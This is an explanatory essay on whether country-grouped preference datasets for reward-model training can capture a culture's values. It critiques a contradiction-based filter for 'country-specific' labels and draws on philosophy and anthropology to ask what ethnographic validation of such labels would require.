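# Whether preference datasets can represent a culture's values, and what ethnographic validation would require

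## Preference data and the claims made for it

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt each annotator judged better. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, towards the answers that people favour. Some researchers now sort the choices by the annotators' country and use those from Brazil or India, for example, to adapt a model to that country. National preference data are choices that developers group in this way and treat as representing the country.

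The motive for collecting local preference data is that language models' answers lean towards certain values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the answers of 21 language models with the choices of people in five countries on two scales of values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The models' English answers lay almost entirely towards the secular and autonomous ends, a region that held only 41 per cent of the people's scores. Local data might correct that lean, but whether they also represent a culture's values depends on what a single choice records and how it is later used.

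### From one choice to a tuned model

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers the support of the user's faith, and the other gives a secular reminder that healing takes time. Suppose an annotator in Brazil sees both and picks the religious one. This choice is a pairwise judgment. The researchers store the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and the annotator's country as a preference label. The label includes a reason for the choice only if the researchers ask for one. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that every response on the screen may be poor.

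The label then helps to train a reward model, usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that its output for any prompt and response is a single number. The standard recipe assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r1 and r2 are the scores of two responses, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

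If the religious response scores 1.5 and the secular one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that the religious response is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 1/1.37 = 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because the formula uses only the difference, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own.

Training corrects the reward model's initially poor scores by adjusting its parameters to minimize the average penalty over all labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the religious response and 1.31 if the annotator picked the secular one. If 73 of 100 Brazilian annotators pick the religious response, the best fit is again a score difference of about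 1. The fit would be the same if all 100 were undecided and each picked it 73 times in 100, so one score per response cannot show whether people in a country disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely. One label has almost no effect, but after many like the Brazilian one, the tuned model will mention faith in its condolences more often, including to secular Brazilians. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, but it needs the same labels.

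### How researchers make national preference data

The most direct way to learn about a culture's values is to ask residents. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which records their 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system. The researchers then asked each of them for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them or related to their values, and two on something that people in their community or country would disagree about.

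Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four models, instructed to stay within 50 words, answered each one, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor later ratings on earlier ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation for at least one more turn, offering two versions of each reply, which the participant also rated. At the end, participants rated statements about why they had chosen that model and wrote a few sentences about the whole conversation.

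Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to simple choices because a rating shows how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because anyone can later turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They accepted that a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may be another's 50. Economists speak of "revealed preference" when they infer what people want from what they choose, under certain assumptions. Kirk and colleagues instead used the term "contextual preference", meaning only the ratings they observed.

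Later users of PRISM mostly want pairs, which they make by marking the higher-rated response as chosen. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) includes an example. A participant asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza. One model replied that Israel had never used nuclear weapons and that there was no evidence it planned to; the participant gave this response 79. Another model declined to advise on actions that might be unethical or harmful, and got 60. Converting these scores to a pair keeps their order but discards the 19-point gap, so scores of 61 and 60 would have produced the same label. Close scores are more likely after the opening turn, when both responses come from the same model and are more alike.

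Zhang and colleagues collected a larger set from residents, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their main concern was that annotators had too narrow a range of responses to choose from. Researchers usually draw the candidate responses independently from one or more models, and on everyday prompts only 15 per cent of such sets of four, on average, contained a response with traditional values. The annotator in the example above would seldom have had a religious response to pick. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the figure to 60 per cent. They also collected written explanations with 44 per cent of the annotations, so this dataset includes some of the annotators' reasons.

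*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which native speakers write and rate material about their own culture. The dataset has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, most of which native speakers selected from existing collections. Those collections had little on social norms and everyday common sense, so students living abroad searched online forums for posts about culture shock and wrote 646 new questions. Nine annotators then rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the best- and worst-rated answers to a question became the pair. A second group rated a sample again and agreed closely with the first (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). PRISM's participants judged whether they found an answer good, whereas CARE's raters judged whether it was appropriate to the culture, so a Japanese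 annotator could give a high rating to an answer they disliked.

Researchers can also build preference data without collecting new judgments. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn people's answers to an international values survey into prompts, each with one response that fits the answers and one that does not. The pairs look like those in PRISM or CARE and can be used in training the same way, but no survey respondent chose between the two responses.

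### Prediction, population and culture

Researchers can make claims of very different strength for preference data. The most modest is that the data predict what these users will choose. To test this, a researcher trains a reward model on some of the labels and counts how often it scores the chosen response higher in the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. A stricter test, which Oh and colleagues use with PRISM, excludes some participants from training entirely and tests the model on their choices. Success supports the claim for people recruited in the same way and for similar prompts. Making this claim requires no view about why people chose as they did.

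A stronger claim is that the data estimate what a population prefers. Accurate prediction alone cannot support this claim, since a model may accurately predict the preferences of volunteers who are unlike the rest of the population. The researcher needs a sample that matches the population, data collected in languages its members use, and enough answers to the same prompts to calculate a margin of error. Even PRISM, which was designed to widen participation, has census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States.

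The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside Community Alignment comes closer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in samples representative of the five countries by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and picked one of four responses. The researchers wrote three of the four by hand, one for each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. In every country most people scored near the balanced middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of ends. This is good evidence of what the five populations prefer on those prompts. It also shows that preferences vary among Brazilians, for example, and a reward model that gives each response a single score loses that variation.

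The strongest claim, the value claim, is that the data represent a culture's values. Lambert notes that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. A cultural value, in a third sense, is a conception of what is worth wanting or doing that members of a group share, recognise, and use to justify or criticise conduct.

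A perfect sample would not establish a value in this sense. If seven in ten people in a country preferred shorter answers, nobody would conclude that brevity is one of its values. The Brazilian annotator may have picked the religious condolence out of faith, because it sounded warmer, or because it is what one says to the bereaved. To support the value claim, a researcher would need to show what people meant by their choices, that others in the group recognise that meaning, and that they appeal to it when they judge someone's behaviour. Held-out accuracy and margins of error don't measure any of this.

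The dispute is over whether preference data captures values, and researchers do rely on the claim that it does. *PALMs* (2026) describes language models trained separately for each population on pairs from Community Alignment, 192,696 of them for India and 94,380 for Brazil, with personas and written rationales added. The evaluation covers personality, cultural norms, values and morality, on the premise that choices between chatbot replies can teach a model about all four. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that premise for PRISM and Community Alignment, which they think mainly capture preferences over generic assistant responses and do not isolate the values behind them. They do claim that their own dataset captures values, because it is based on a survey.

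In June 2026, Oh and colleagues warned that a set of their own country-specific labels "should not be interpreted as capturing authentic cultural values, which would require ethnographic validation", and they left that validation outside the scope of their paper. Ethnographers study a group by spending a long time among its members. They watch what people do, join in where people allow it, and talk with them in their own terms to learn what their actions mean to them. To validate a preference dataset, ethnographers would do this kind of fieldwork with the people the labels are supposed to represent, and test whether an annotator's choice means what the dataset's makers take it to mean.

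## How one study defined a country's own preferences

Oh and colleagues call some preference labels "true country-specific", but warn against reading them as authentic values. They wanted reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, so they had to separate preferences particular to each country's annotators from those nearly everyone shares. They compared each annotator's choice with the scores of an existing reward model, without asking anyone about values, and counted a choice as the country's own if it contradicted the scores.

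### The filter and the weights

The choices come from PRISM's rated conversations. Oh and colleagues excluded countries with too few participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which they took to represent majority opinion. As a baseline, they used a global reward model, which is trained on broad, mixed preference data. They ran the method with two such models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3, and built a separate set of country models starting from each.

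For every pair, the global model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into p, the probability that the chosen response wins. The filter keeps the pair for training only if

p < τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold between 0 and 1. With τ at 0.5, the filter keeps exactly those pairs in which the global model gave the rejected response the higher score. For OpenAssistant this was 41 per cent of the training pairs. The "true country-specific" test set follows the same rule: it contains every held-out pair in which the label and the global model contradict each other.

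The remaining pairs do not count equally in training. Each has a weight

W = min(e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/β), 1)

where the two r's are the global model's scores and β sets how steeply the weight falls. A pair has full weight if the global model scored the chosen response at least as high as the other. With β at 1, the weight drops to 0.34 if the chosen response scored 1.08 lower, and to 0.002 if it scored 6.25 lower. Training multiplies the pair's penalty by this weight, so the filter picks out contradictions and the weights then almost silence the largest ones.

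Oh and colleagues argue that a small contradiction may be a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an annotator's error or an outlying opinion. Some of their extreme cases support this, such as an answer about slices of cheesecake that trails off into program code. But they also point out that choices are noisy when two responses are about equally good. An annotator with no preference between them will contradict the global model about half the time, so some small contradictions are noise too.

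### What the method achieved

The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contradictions only | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55 | 0 by definition | 62.55 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the country's pairs | 62.12 | 27.37 | 62.86 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 39.11 |
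| Weights only | 61.13 | 18.21 | 63.01 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 | 61.79 |

With OpenAssistant, the tuned method beat the global model by almost five points and ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points. Its threshold of 0.7 also admitted pairs where the global model mildly favoured the annotator's choice, and these made up about three in ten of the pairs it kept.

The gain might have come from using a smaller training set, so Oh and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the same size, with the same weights. Models trained on these subsets averaged 60.26 per cent, compared with 63.73 for the informed filter in that comparison. The difference was largest in Mexico and Chile, while in South Africa the random subsets did slightly better. This is good evidence that the global model's scores can help pick useful training pairs, at least for OpenAssistant. With Tülu 3, the filter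 did not improve results, and using the weights alone worked best.

Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with national opinion survey answers for four countries where the method had done well on PRISM. Average similarity rose from 82.99 to 89.68, where 100 is a perfect match, although Australia's fell slightly. Different people answered the surveys, so the models may have learnt something that holds beyond PRISM's participants. That something need not be specific to each country, because this comparison tests each model only against its own country's answers. Chile's similarity would have risen just as much if the Chilean model had matched Mexican answers as closely as Chilean ones.

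These results support the claim that the method predicts choices, but the figures for contradictions are harder to reconcile with the idea that those pairs capture a country's distinctive preferences. The model trained with the filter alone predicted 63 per cent of contradictions but did worse than guessing overall. The averages imply that it was right on only about 35 per cent of the pairs where annotator and global model agreed, so it had partly learnt to reverse the global model's ranking. The tuned method predicted best overall but was wrong on more than 70 per cent of the contradictions, which the definition treats as the country's own preferences. Oh and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because they think a high score on contradictions may indicate a model skewed towards extreme opinions.

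### What a contradiction can consist of

A South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty. One response put the number at 53 as of 2021, citing Amnesty, and the participant gave it 85 out of 100. The other began by saying that it was difficult to give a precise number, and got 30. The global model scored them −0.06 and 1.02, which makes p 0.25, so this pair passes the filter. Neither response takes a side on the death penalty, so the preference isn't evidence of a cultural view about it. The participant had asked for a number and preferred the answer that gave one, as people in many countries would. The preference might reflect a South African taste for directness, but one pair isn't enough to distinguish that from one person's taste.

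In a Canadian case, the participant asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. The rejected response began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". It reads as if the language model had continued the user's message instead of answering it. The global model nevertheless scored it 6.25 points above the alternative, so p was close to zero. The participant gave the two responses 11 and 31, apparently disliked both, and chose the one that was at least an answer. The simplest explanation is that the response was malformed and the global model scored it wrongly.

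The same fault appears in an Israeli pair about mowing a lawn, where the rejected text continues with a complaint about the cost of a mower instead of answering. The global model scored the real answer far higher, so the filter removed the pair as a generic preference. Both participants chose an answer over a malfunction, and the other pair counted as distinctive only because the global model missed the fault in it.

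Some contradictions rest on very small differences in ratings. A Chilean participant asked for reasons not to cheat in final exams and rated two responses 94 and 93. Both argued against cheating. Because the global model favoured the response rated 93, the one-point difference counts as a preference specific to Chile under the definition.

A pair of responses from New Zealand is a better candidate for a difference in values. The question was whether schools should teach gender studies to children. One response stated no definitive view, and the other called it important for children to learn about the subject. The participant scored them 100 and 56, while the global model slightly favoured the second. The participant may object to such lessons, or may think that a chatbot should not take a side. Either reason could reflect a value, but the label does not show which one.

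Other work on PRISM suggests that the ordinary explanations are common. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many subsets of the data and tested them on the rest. (Shutova also co-wrote the seven-country study.) Whether a reward model predicted a choice depended most on which language model had written the responses, and only modestly on participants' characteristics. The reward models had learnt to favour length and compliance, so they did badly on unseen pairs where people had chosen a brief answer or a refusal. If a global model also favours length and compliance, such choices will enter every country's set of contradictions. Verhoeven and colleagues also found a group of moderately predictable pairs with opinionated answers to political questions, where the better response may depend on the user's stance. Some contradictions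 therefore probably do reflect values, but the filter doesn't separate them from the rest.

In datasets with no country grouping, researchers often treat the same pattern as error. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that contradicted a reward model, which was 25 per cent of one dataset and 20 per cent of another. Language models trained on the altered datasets did better in both cases, with the win rate against a baseline rising from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on the first. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also reports an improvement from reversing the fifth of labels that its reward models supported least. Better average results don't prove that each reversed label was a mistake, and some may have been minority opinions. Because one study can reverse a label for the same contradiction that leads another to call it cultural, the contradiction alone can't show whether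 the label is an error or a cultural preference.

### How many contradictions could be cultural

A hypothetical example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose annotators in one country judge 1,000 pairs, 50 of their choices reflect a real cultural difference, and the global model contradicts all 50, so the filter catches every one. If the model is also wrong on 30 per cent of the other 950 for ordinary reasons, the filter keeps another 285 pairs. Only 50 of the 335 "country-specific" preferences, or 15 per cent, would then be cultural.

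The figure of 50 is a guess, but 30 per cent is not too high an estimate of how often a reward model is wrong. OpenAssistant contradicted 41 per cent of the held-out choices in the seven countries, and Tülu 3 contradicted 37 per cent. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on PRISM choices from all countries together, and it failed to predict 36 per cent of the choices of participants who were not in its training data. People also disagree on this kind of task. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which specially trained annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on only 70 per cent of 209 pairs, with ties allowed.

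The result depends heavily on how common cultural differences are. At the same 30 per cent error rate, about 231 of the 1,000 choices would have to reflect cultural differences to make up half of what the filter keeps. That is conceivable for PRISM, where the researchers asked for some conversations on contested subjects, but much less likely for questions about lawns and cheesecake. Oh and colleagues do not estimate the proportion, and it cannot be calculated from accuracy scores.

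### Distinctive preferences and shared values

Even an error-free filter would leave out much of what a culture values, because it discards the choices on which a country's annotators and the global model agree. Suppose Chilean annotators consistently prefer advice to be honest with one's family, and the global model also scores such advice higher. The filter removes all of those pairs as generic, although honesty may be central to how Chileans judge one another. At best, the filter finds how a country's preferences differ from the global model's, not everything its people authentically value.

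Which preferences count as a country's own also depends on the global model. When Oh and colleagues replaced OpenAssistant with Tülu 3, the share of Canadian test choices that contradicted the global model fell from 40 to 31 per cent, and the Chilean share fell from 45 to 36, although the choices themselves had not changed. If developers improved the global model with more Chilean data, even fewer choices would count as Chile's own, and if the model predicted every Chilean choice, none would.

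Oh and colleagues describe the global model as a stand-in for mainstream or consensus preferences and say they do not assume it is correct. The consensus it represents depends on which model is used. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of PRISM's participants on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The closest model scored 0.93 and the furthest 0.73, and the choice of model affected the match more than the demographic group did. A researcher who used a different one of the seven as the global model could therefore find different distinctive preferences in the same people.

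The paper's wording varies on this point. In the introduction, Oh and colleagues write that pairs which contradict the global model "represent genuinely distinctive cultural preferences". When they describe the evaluation, they say only that these pairs "operationally define" the preferences that differ from global consensus, and add the warning about ethnographic validation. In the impact statement, they call the definition "a measurement convenience". The disclaimer is the accurate version because the procedure doesn't examine what a choice meant to the person who made it.

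The researchers take a later test to confirm the stronger reading, that the filter identifies culturally distinctive preferences. Models trained on the filtered pairs predicted 28.98 per cent of the contradictions in the test set, against 20.64 per cent for models trained on random subsets. But the filter and the test set both select pairs that contradict the same global model, so training on some of these pairs should help predict others whether the contradictions reflect values, malformed text or a liking for short answers.

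### Controls that would test the cultural reading

Oh and colleagues could run two useful checks on existing data. One is to apply the same filter to American and British participants. If the global model also contradicts about 40 per cent of their choices, and the examples look similar, then such contradictions are not specific to the cultures of the other seven countries. The study left out this comparison by treating the United States and Britain as the majority.

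The other check is to shuffle the country labels by assigning participants at random to seven made-up countries of the same sizes as the real ones, then repeating the filtering, training and testing. Any gain that remained would come from fitting the models to PRISM in general, with its short answers and mixture of chatbots, and only the rest of the original gain could come from nationality. Because the country samples are small, researchers would need to repeat the shuffle many times to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

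The nearest existing evidence is in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The study selected PRISM pairs on which automatic judges disagreed and asked language models to predict the participant's choice, with or without the participant's demographic details. The details raised the smallest model's accuracy from 51.65 to 54.95 per cent. The middle model's accuracy rose from 52.80 to 54.06 per cent and the largest model's fell from 54.35 to 53.89, but these changes are small given margins of error of about 1.2 points on each figure. Demographic details thus did little to help the two larger models predict contested choices, although a model trained on choices from each group might learn more from them.

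A further control would require new data, with the same people judging the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, including 74 per cent of those where they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent of those where they had called it slightly better. The participants were judging responses to their own queries, some of which drew on their personal details, so these rates may not apply to PRISM. They still suggest that a choice like the Chilean one, with its one-point gap, could easily reverse if the person were asked again. Contradictions that recurred would be more than momentary noise, but some could still reflect a stable preference for short answers.

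## What an authentic cultural value would be

To check whether labels like those of Oh and colleagues capture "authentic cultural values", a researcher would need to know how a value differs from a preference and what "authentic" adds.

### Preferences, habits, norms and values

A daughter who has left her village to work in a garment factory might send most of her wages to her parents every month. She might resent doing so, but still criticise a sister who earned as much and sent nothing.

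Social scientists have defined "value" in ways that lead to different conclusions about the daughter. Kilmann (2018) lists a definition from Stuart Dodd, who equated a value, for purposes of measurement, with "what the respondent says he wants". Under this definition, every honest preference label records a value. The daughter wants to keep her wages, so keeping them would be her value, and it would be hard to explain why she criticises her sister.

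Kilmann also quotes a stricter definition from the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who defined a value as a conception of the desirable, held by a person or a group, that influences which means and ends they select. The desirable is narrower than what people desire, since they desire many things that they do not think they ought to. In Kluckhohn's example, a man who prefers spinach to broccoli is expressing a preference if he simply likes it better, but a value if he defends his choice by pointing to the vitamins. A value requires some standard behind the choice, whether moral, aesthetic or practical.

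Under this distinction, the daughter can hold a value that conflicts with her preference. The table separates four possible explanations for her monthly payment.

| | What it would be in her case | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | She would rather keep the money | She hides a pay rise from her parents |
| Habit | She sends the money on payday without thinking about it | She forgets one month and feels no guilt |
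| Norm | People in her village expect working daughters to send money home | Neighbours gossip about a daughter who stops |
| Value | She thinks a grown child ought to support her parents | She gives this as her reason and is ashamed when she falls short |

Norms and values are the easiest to confuse. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) describes norms as shared expectations that individuals may accept, negotiate or depart from. The daughter's payments follow the norm whether she makes them out of habit, conviction or fear of gossip, so the payments alone cannot show what she values.

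Her criticism of her sister is better evidence, although it has other possible explanations. If the sister sends nothing, the daughter may have to send more, or the gossip may spoil her own chances of marriage. She may also feel that if she has to suffer, her sister should too. A researcher could ask whether she would think badly of a stranger's daughter who sent nothing, since she has nothing to gain in that case, and whether she would think badly of herself if she stopped sending and nobody ever found out. If she answers yes to both, she probably holds the value.

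### What her resentment shows

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. This distinction offers a way to interpret the resentment. The daughter wants to keep her wages, but she may also wish that she didn't want to and could give gladly, or she may wish that she didn't feel bound by the duty.

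A Pomona College teaching page on Frankfurt discusses an unwilling addict, whose craving moves him to act although he does not want it to. Frankfurt held that, for this reason, the addict lacks freedom of the will. If the daughter wishes she could stop caring about the duty, she resembles the addict, and her payments are poor evidence of what she values. If she wishes she were more generous, her payments express a desire she stands behind, and she would like to lose her resentment.

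A second-order desire need not involve any judgment of worth, though. A dieter may want to stop craving cake only because the craving is a nuisance. Charles Taylor took up Frankfurt's idea and added this judgment. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) describes his distinction between two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, a person considers what they feel like or what is convenient, as when choosing vanilla ice cream over strawberry. In strong evaluation, they rank desires as higher or lower, noble or base. Meijer's example is someone who leaves an ice cream uneaten to save a drowning child. This person could not treat ceasing to care about drowning children as a harmless change of taste, like no longer wanting vanilla.

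Taylor thought these standards were independent of a person's desires, so the person could use them to judge those desires. The daughter can therefore be resentful and still hold the value. If supporting her parents is a strong evaluation for her, she will think it selfish to keep the money even in the months when she most wants to.

Many people would struggle to explain their values as clearly as this. Kluckhohn allowed for values that people rarely put into words and that an observer has to infer from their behaviour, but he required the observer to state each value in terms the person could understand and accept or reject. Without this check, a researcher could attribute almost any value to the daughter. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, Kluckhohn (1958) thought that researchers could describe values as objectively as other cultural facts, using what people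 say and do and what they fail to say and don't do. He found it fairly easy to establish the standards that people state, and harder to describe how those standards guide their choices.

### Sincerity and freedom from pressure

Suppose the daughter becomes an annotator and reads a prompt from a woman who wants to stop sending money home. One response advises the woman to keep supporting her parents, and the other tells her that her wages are her own. The daughter picks the dutiful response. Her label can be authentic in one sense but not in others. People who call it authentic could mean that she sincerely holds the value, that she formed it without deprivation or pressure, that her community shares and recognises it, or that earlier generations handed it down unaltered.

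The label would be insincere if she picked the dutiful response because she thought the company expected traditional answers from her country, or because a supervisor might see her choice. A researcher could let her choose again in private and ask whether she stands by her first answer. Her conduct in her own life would not settle whether she was sincere. Kluckhohn pointed out that someone who lies under unusual stress may still value truthfulness, and the daughter may still value supporting her parents if she misses a payment to them so that she can clear a debt.

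Whether a label is sincere also depends on what the researchers asked. If CARE's raters gave high scores to culturally appropriate answers that they disliked, they were honest, but it would be a mistake to read those scores as their own values. Even a sincere label may express a conviction that nobody else in the rater's community shares, so sincerity alone can't make a value cultural.

Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing or deciding to. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

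Amartya Sen saw the same process in poverty. People who have been poor all their lives may learn to want little, because constant longing would be hard to bear, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they live. He cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began to ease. Almost half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. She earned less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but did not protest, because she saw no alternative.

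If authenticity required freedom from such pressure, the daughter's label would not count as authentic if she valued sending her wages to her parents only because she had never been able to keep them. Evidence for this would be that she changed her mind once she had other options. For example, if her parents started to receive a pension, she might come to see her earlier view as resignation.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader agreed that people in bad conditions may form preferences that are bad for them, but not that they therefore lack agency. A woman who accepts an unfair arrangement may have weighed her options carefully and be getting something in return. The daughter who sends her wages home may gain her parents' consent to live in the city and postpone marriage, and a home to return to if the factory closes. Khader thought such preferences were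 a problem because they harm people's basic flourishing. She wanted outsiders to discuss them with the people concerned instead of dismissing them as products of a damaged will.

Khader's reply is a good reason not to make freedom from pressure a test of authenticity. Everyone, including the children of rich families, forms values under influences they did not choose. A test that excluded values formed in deprivation would exclude poor people's values first. It would also require researchers to decide what a flourishing life is before they could find out what a group values. But Khader's argument also implies that if the daughter sends money only in exchange for her freedom, her payments show agency but not that she approves of the arrangement. To learn whether she approves, a researcher would have to examine her sincerity rather than the pressure on her.

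### Whether old values are more authentic

In everyday speech, "authentic" often means old and unchanged. In this sense, a label would be inauthentic if historical records showed that the value behind it was recent or came from abroad.

Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger's collection *The Invention of Tradition* (1983) shows how often this standard would give odd results. In one chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper credits the modern Scottish kilt to an eighteenth-century English ironmaster and dates separate clan tartans even later. Ranger's chapter describes how British officials in colonial Africa recorded flexible practices as fixed and ancient custom, which helped elders control the young and men control women. Hobsbawm adds that people who live by custom have always had to adapt it to changing circumstances.

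The daughter's duty to give her family a share of her factory wages is another example. It cannot be older than the factories, although it may have grown out of an older expectation that daughters help with the harvest. If only unaltered values were authentic, this duty would not count, even though she, her parents and their neighbours judge one another by it. A ceremony that villagers keep up only for tourists could count if it was old and unchanged. Age is therefore a poor guide to what people value now. Still, the historical research is a reason to be careful when annotators say that their people have always done something, because the claim may be false and may suit some members of the group better than others.

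### Whether there is a culture to represent

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod made a more basic objection in a 1991 essay, cited here in its Spanish edition, *Escribir contra la cultura* (2012). She argues that anthropologists who write about cultural differences also help to create and maintain them. In her view, the idea of culture makes the separation between groups look obvious and implies a ranking of them, much as the idea of race did before.

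In *Writing Against Culture*, Abu-Lughod writes that "Culture is the essential tool for making other." She also objects that general statements about a group make it seem uniform, coherent and timeless. An anthropologist who is a "halfie", her term for someone whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, education abroad or parentage, cannot easily write about "them" as people quite separate from "us". Abu-Lughod recommends "ethnographies of the particular", which describe particular people in their own circumstances.

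Her criticism applies fairly strongly to the seven-country study. Oh and colleagues filtered out most of what a country's annotators had in common with everyone else, which made Chileans look more different from other people than they are. They also treated the Chilean participants as one group, regardless of differences among them.

If Abu-Lughod is right, researchers can't treat "Brazilian culture" as a single object with clear boundaries and find out what it values. But people still hold one another to standards, and a researcher can study how they do it without assuming that the group is uniform or closed. In the daughter's village, the researcher can ask who appeals to a child's duty, against whom, and which replies others accept. Her brother may say that a son has to save for a house first. A cousin may say that parents shouldn't live off their children. They disagree about who owes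 what, but they all understand "she has forgotten her parents" as a serious accusation that needs an answer, and arguments of this kind are evidence that the villagers share a value.

### Recognition by other members

The most usable sense of "authentic" therefore combines recognition with sincerity. A label is authentic evidence of a cultural value if the annotator chose it for a reason she stands by, and if other members of the group accept that reason as relevant when they justify or criticise conduct. They may disagree about how much it matters. The value may be new, borrowed or acquired under pressure. The researcher has to say which people recognise it, and when, because both can change.

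In this sense, the daughter's label would be inauthentic if people in her village found her reason strange, or knew it only as something foreigners expect them to say. It would also be inauthentic if everyone recognised the reason but hardly anyone believed in it. Kluckhohn thought that most members of a group may conform only on the surface and mislead one another until a crisis reveals what they think. In the village, each family might be reluctant to insist on the payments but do so because it fears the others' judgment. The label would then be evidence of a norm but not of a value.

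Recognition doesn't require consensus, as the study by Borah and colleagues illustrates. They built situations in which a cultural expectation conflicts with a personal preference. At an Indian dinner, for instance, a guest is supposed to wait for the host but would like to start while the food is hot. Participants from five countries decided which should prevail, and they agreed least when the situation was set in their own culture. Borah and colleagues take this as a sign of pluralism within cultures. Participants were deciding whether the norm should give way, so their disagreement doesn't show that they doubted it existed. The result suggests that strong agreement is a poor test of authenticity. People may agree more about a culture they know mainly by its rules than about their own, where they also know the exceptions.

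Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, is sceptical of any attempt to extract values from behaviour, because she thinks values emerge in social practice. One of her examples comes from Marcel Mauss's study of gifts. A person who receives a gift should give something back, but only after a delay, because immediate repayment would turn the gift into a transaction. The daughter's payments may be similar. If she paid her parents the same total in one lump sum and declared the matter closed, they might take it as an insult.

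Schmer-Galunder also objects to treating values as quantities to maximise. Taking as many risks as possible, for example, is not courage, and a daughter who went hungry to send her parents more money would probably alarm them. This is a serious objection to training a model to produce ever more of whatever its reward model scores as dutiful. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a label can be evidence of a value, since evidence need not contain everything that the value means in practice.

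Power is a harder problem for recognition. The daughter may accept the elders' reasons as relevant partly because she has to answer to the elders. Researchers would therefore need to hear from the people a value disadvantages as well as those it benefits, and to report the disputes between them. A disputed value can still be cultural, since people can sincerely hold and widely recognise a value that treats some of them badly.

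### Whether a language model should act on the value

Suppose researchers confirm all this and find that people in the daughter's region do recognise a duty to send wages home. A developer could then train a language model to advise daughters there to keep sending money, but findings about what people value cannot settle whether the developer should.

The main argument for following local values is respect for communities. People have a strong interest in living by standards they recognise and in deciding for themselves how to change them. A model with other standards could influence thousands of private conversations, in which the rest of the community has no chance to respond. Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving the model as it is. Zhang and colleagues found that models' English answers already lean towards secular values and individual autonomy, so telling the daughter her wages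 are her own isn't neutral either.

Schmer-Galunder argues that people do not learn what things mean in other societies by learning to build models, and she wants to transfer the authority to interpret values to the communities affected. She admits that anthropology, her own discipline, has a poor record. Anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial administration, and they imposed categories on people who had no part in making them. Ethnographers who checked a dataset would therefore have no automatic claim to speak for the people in it.

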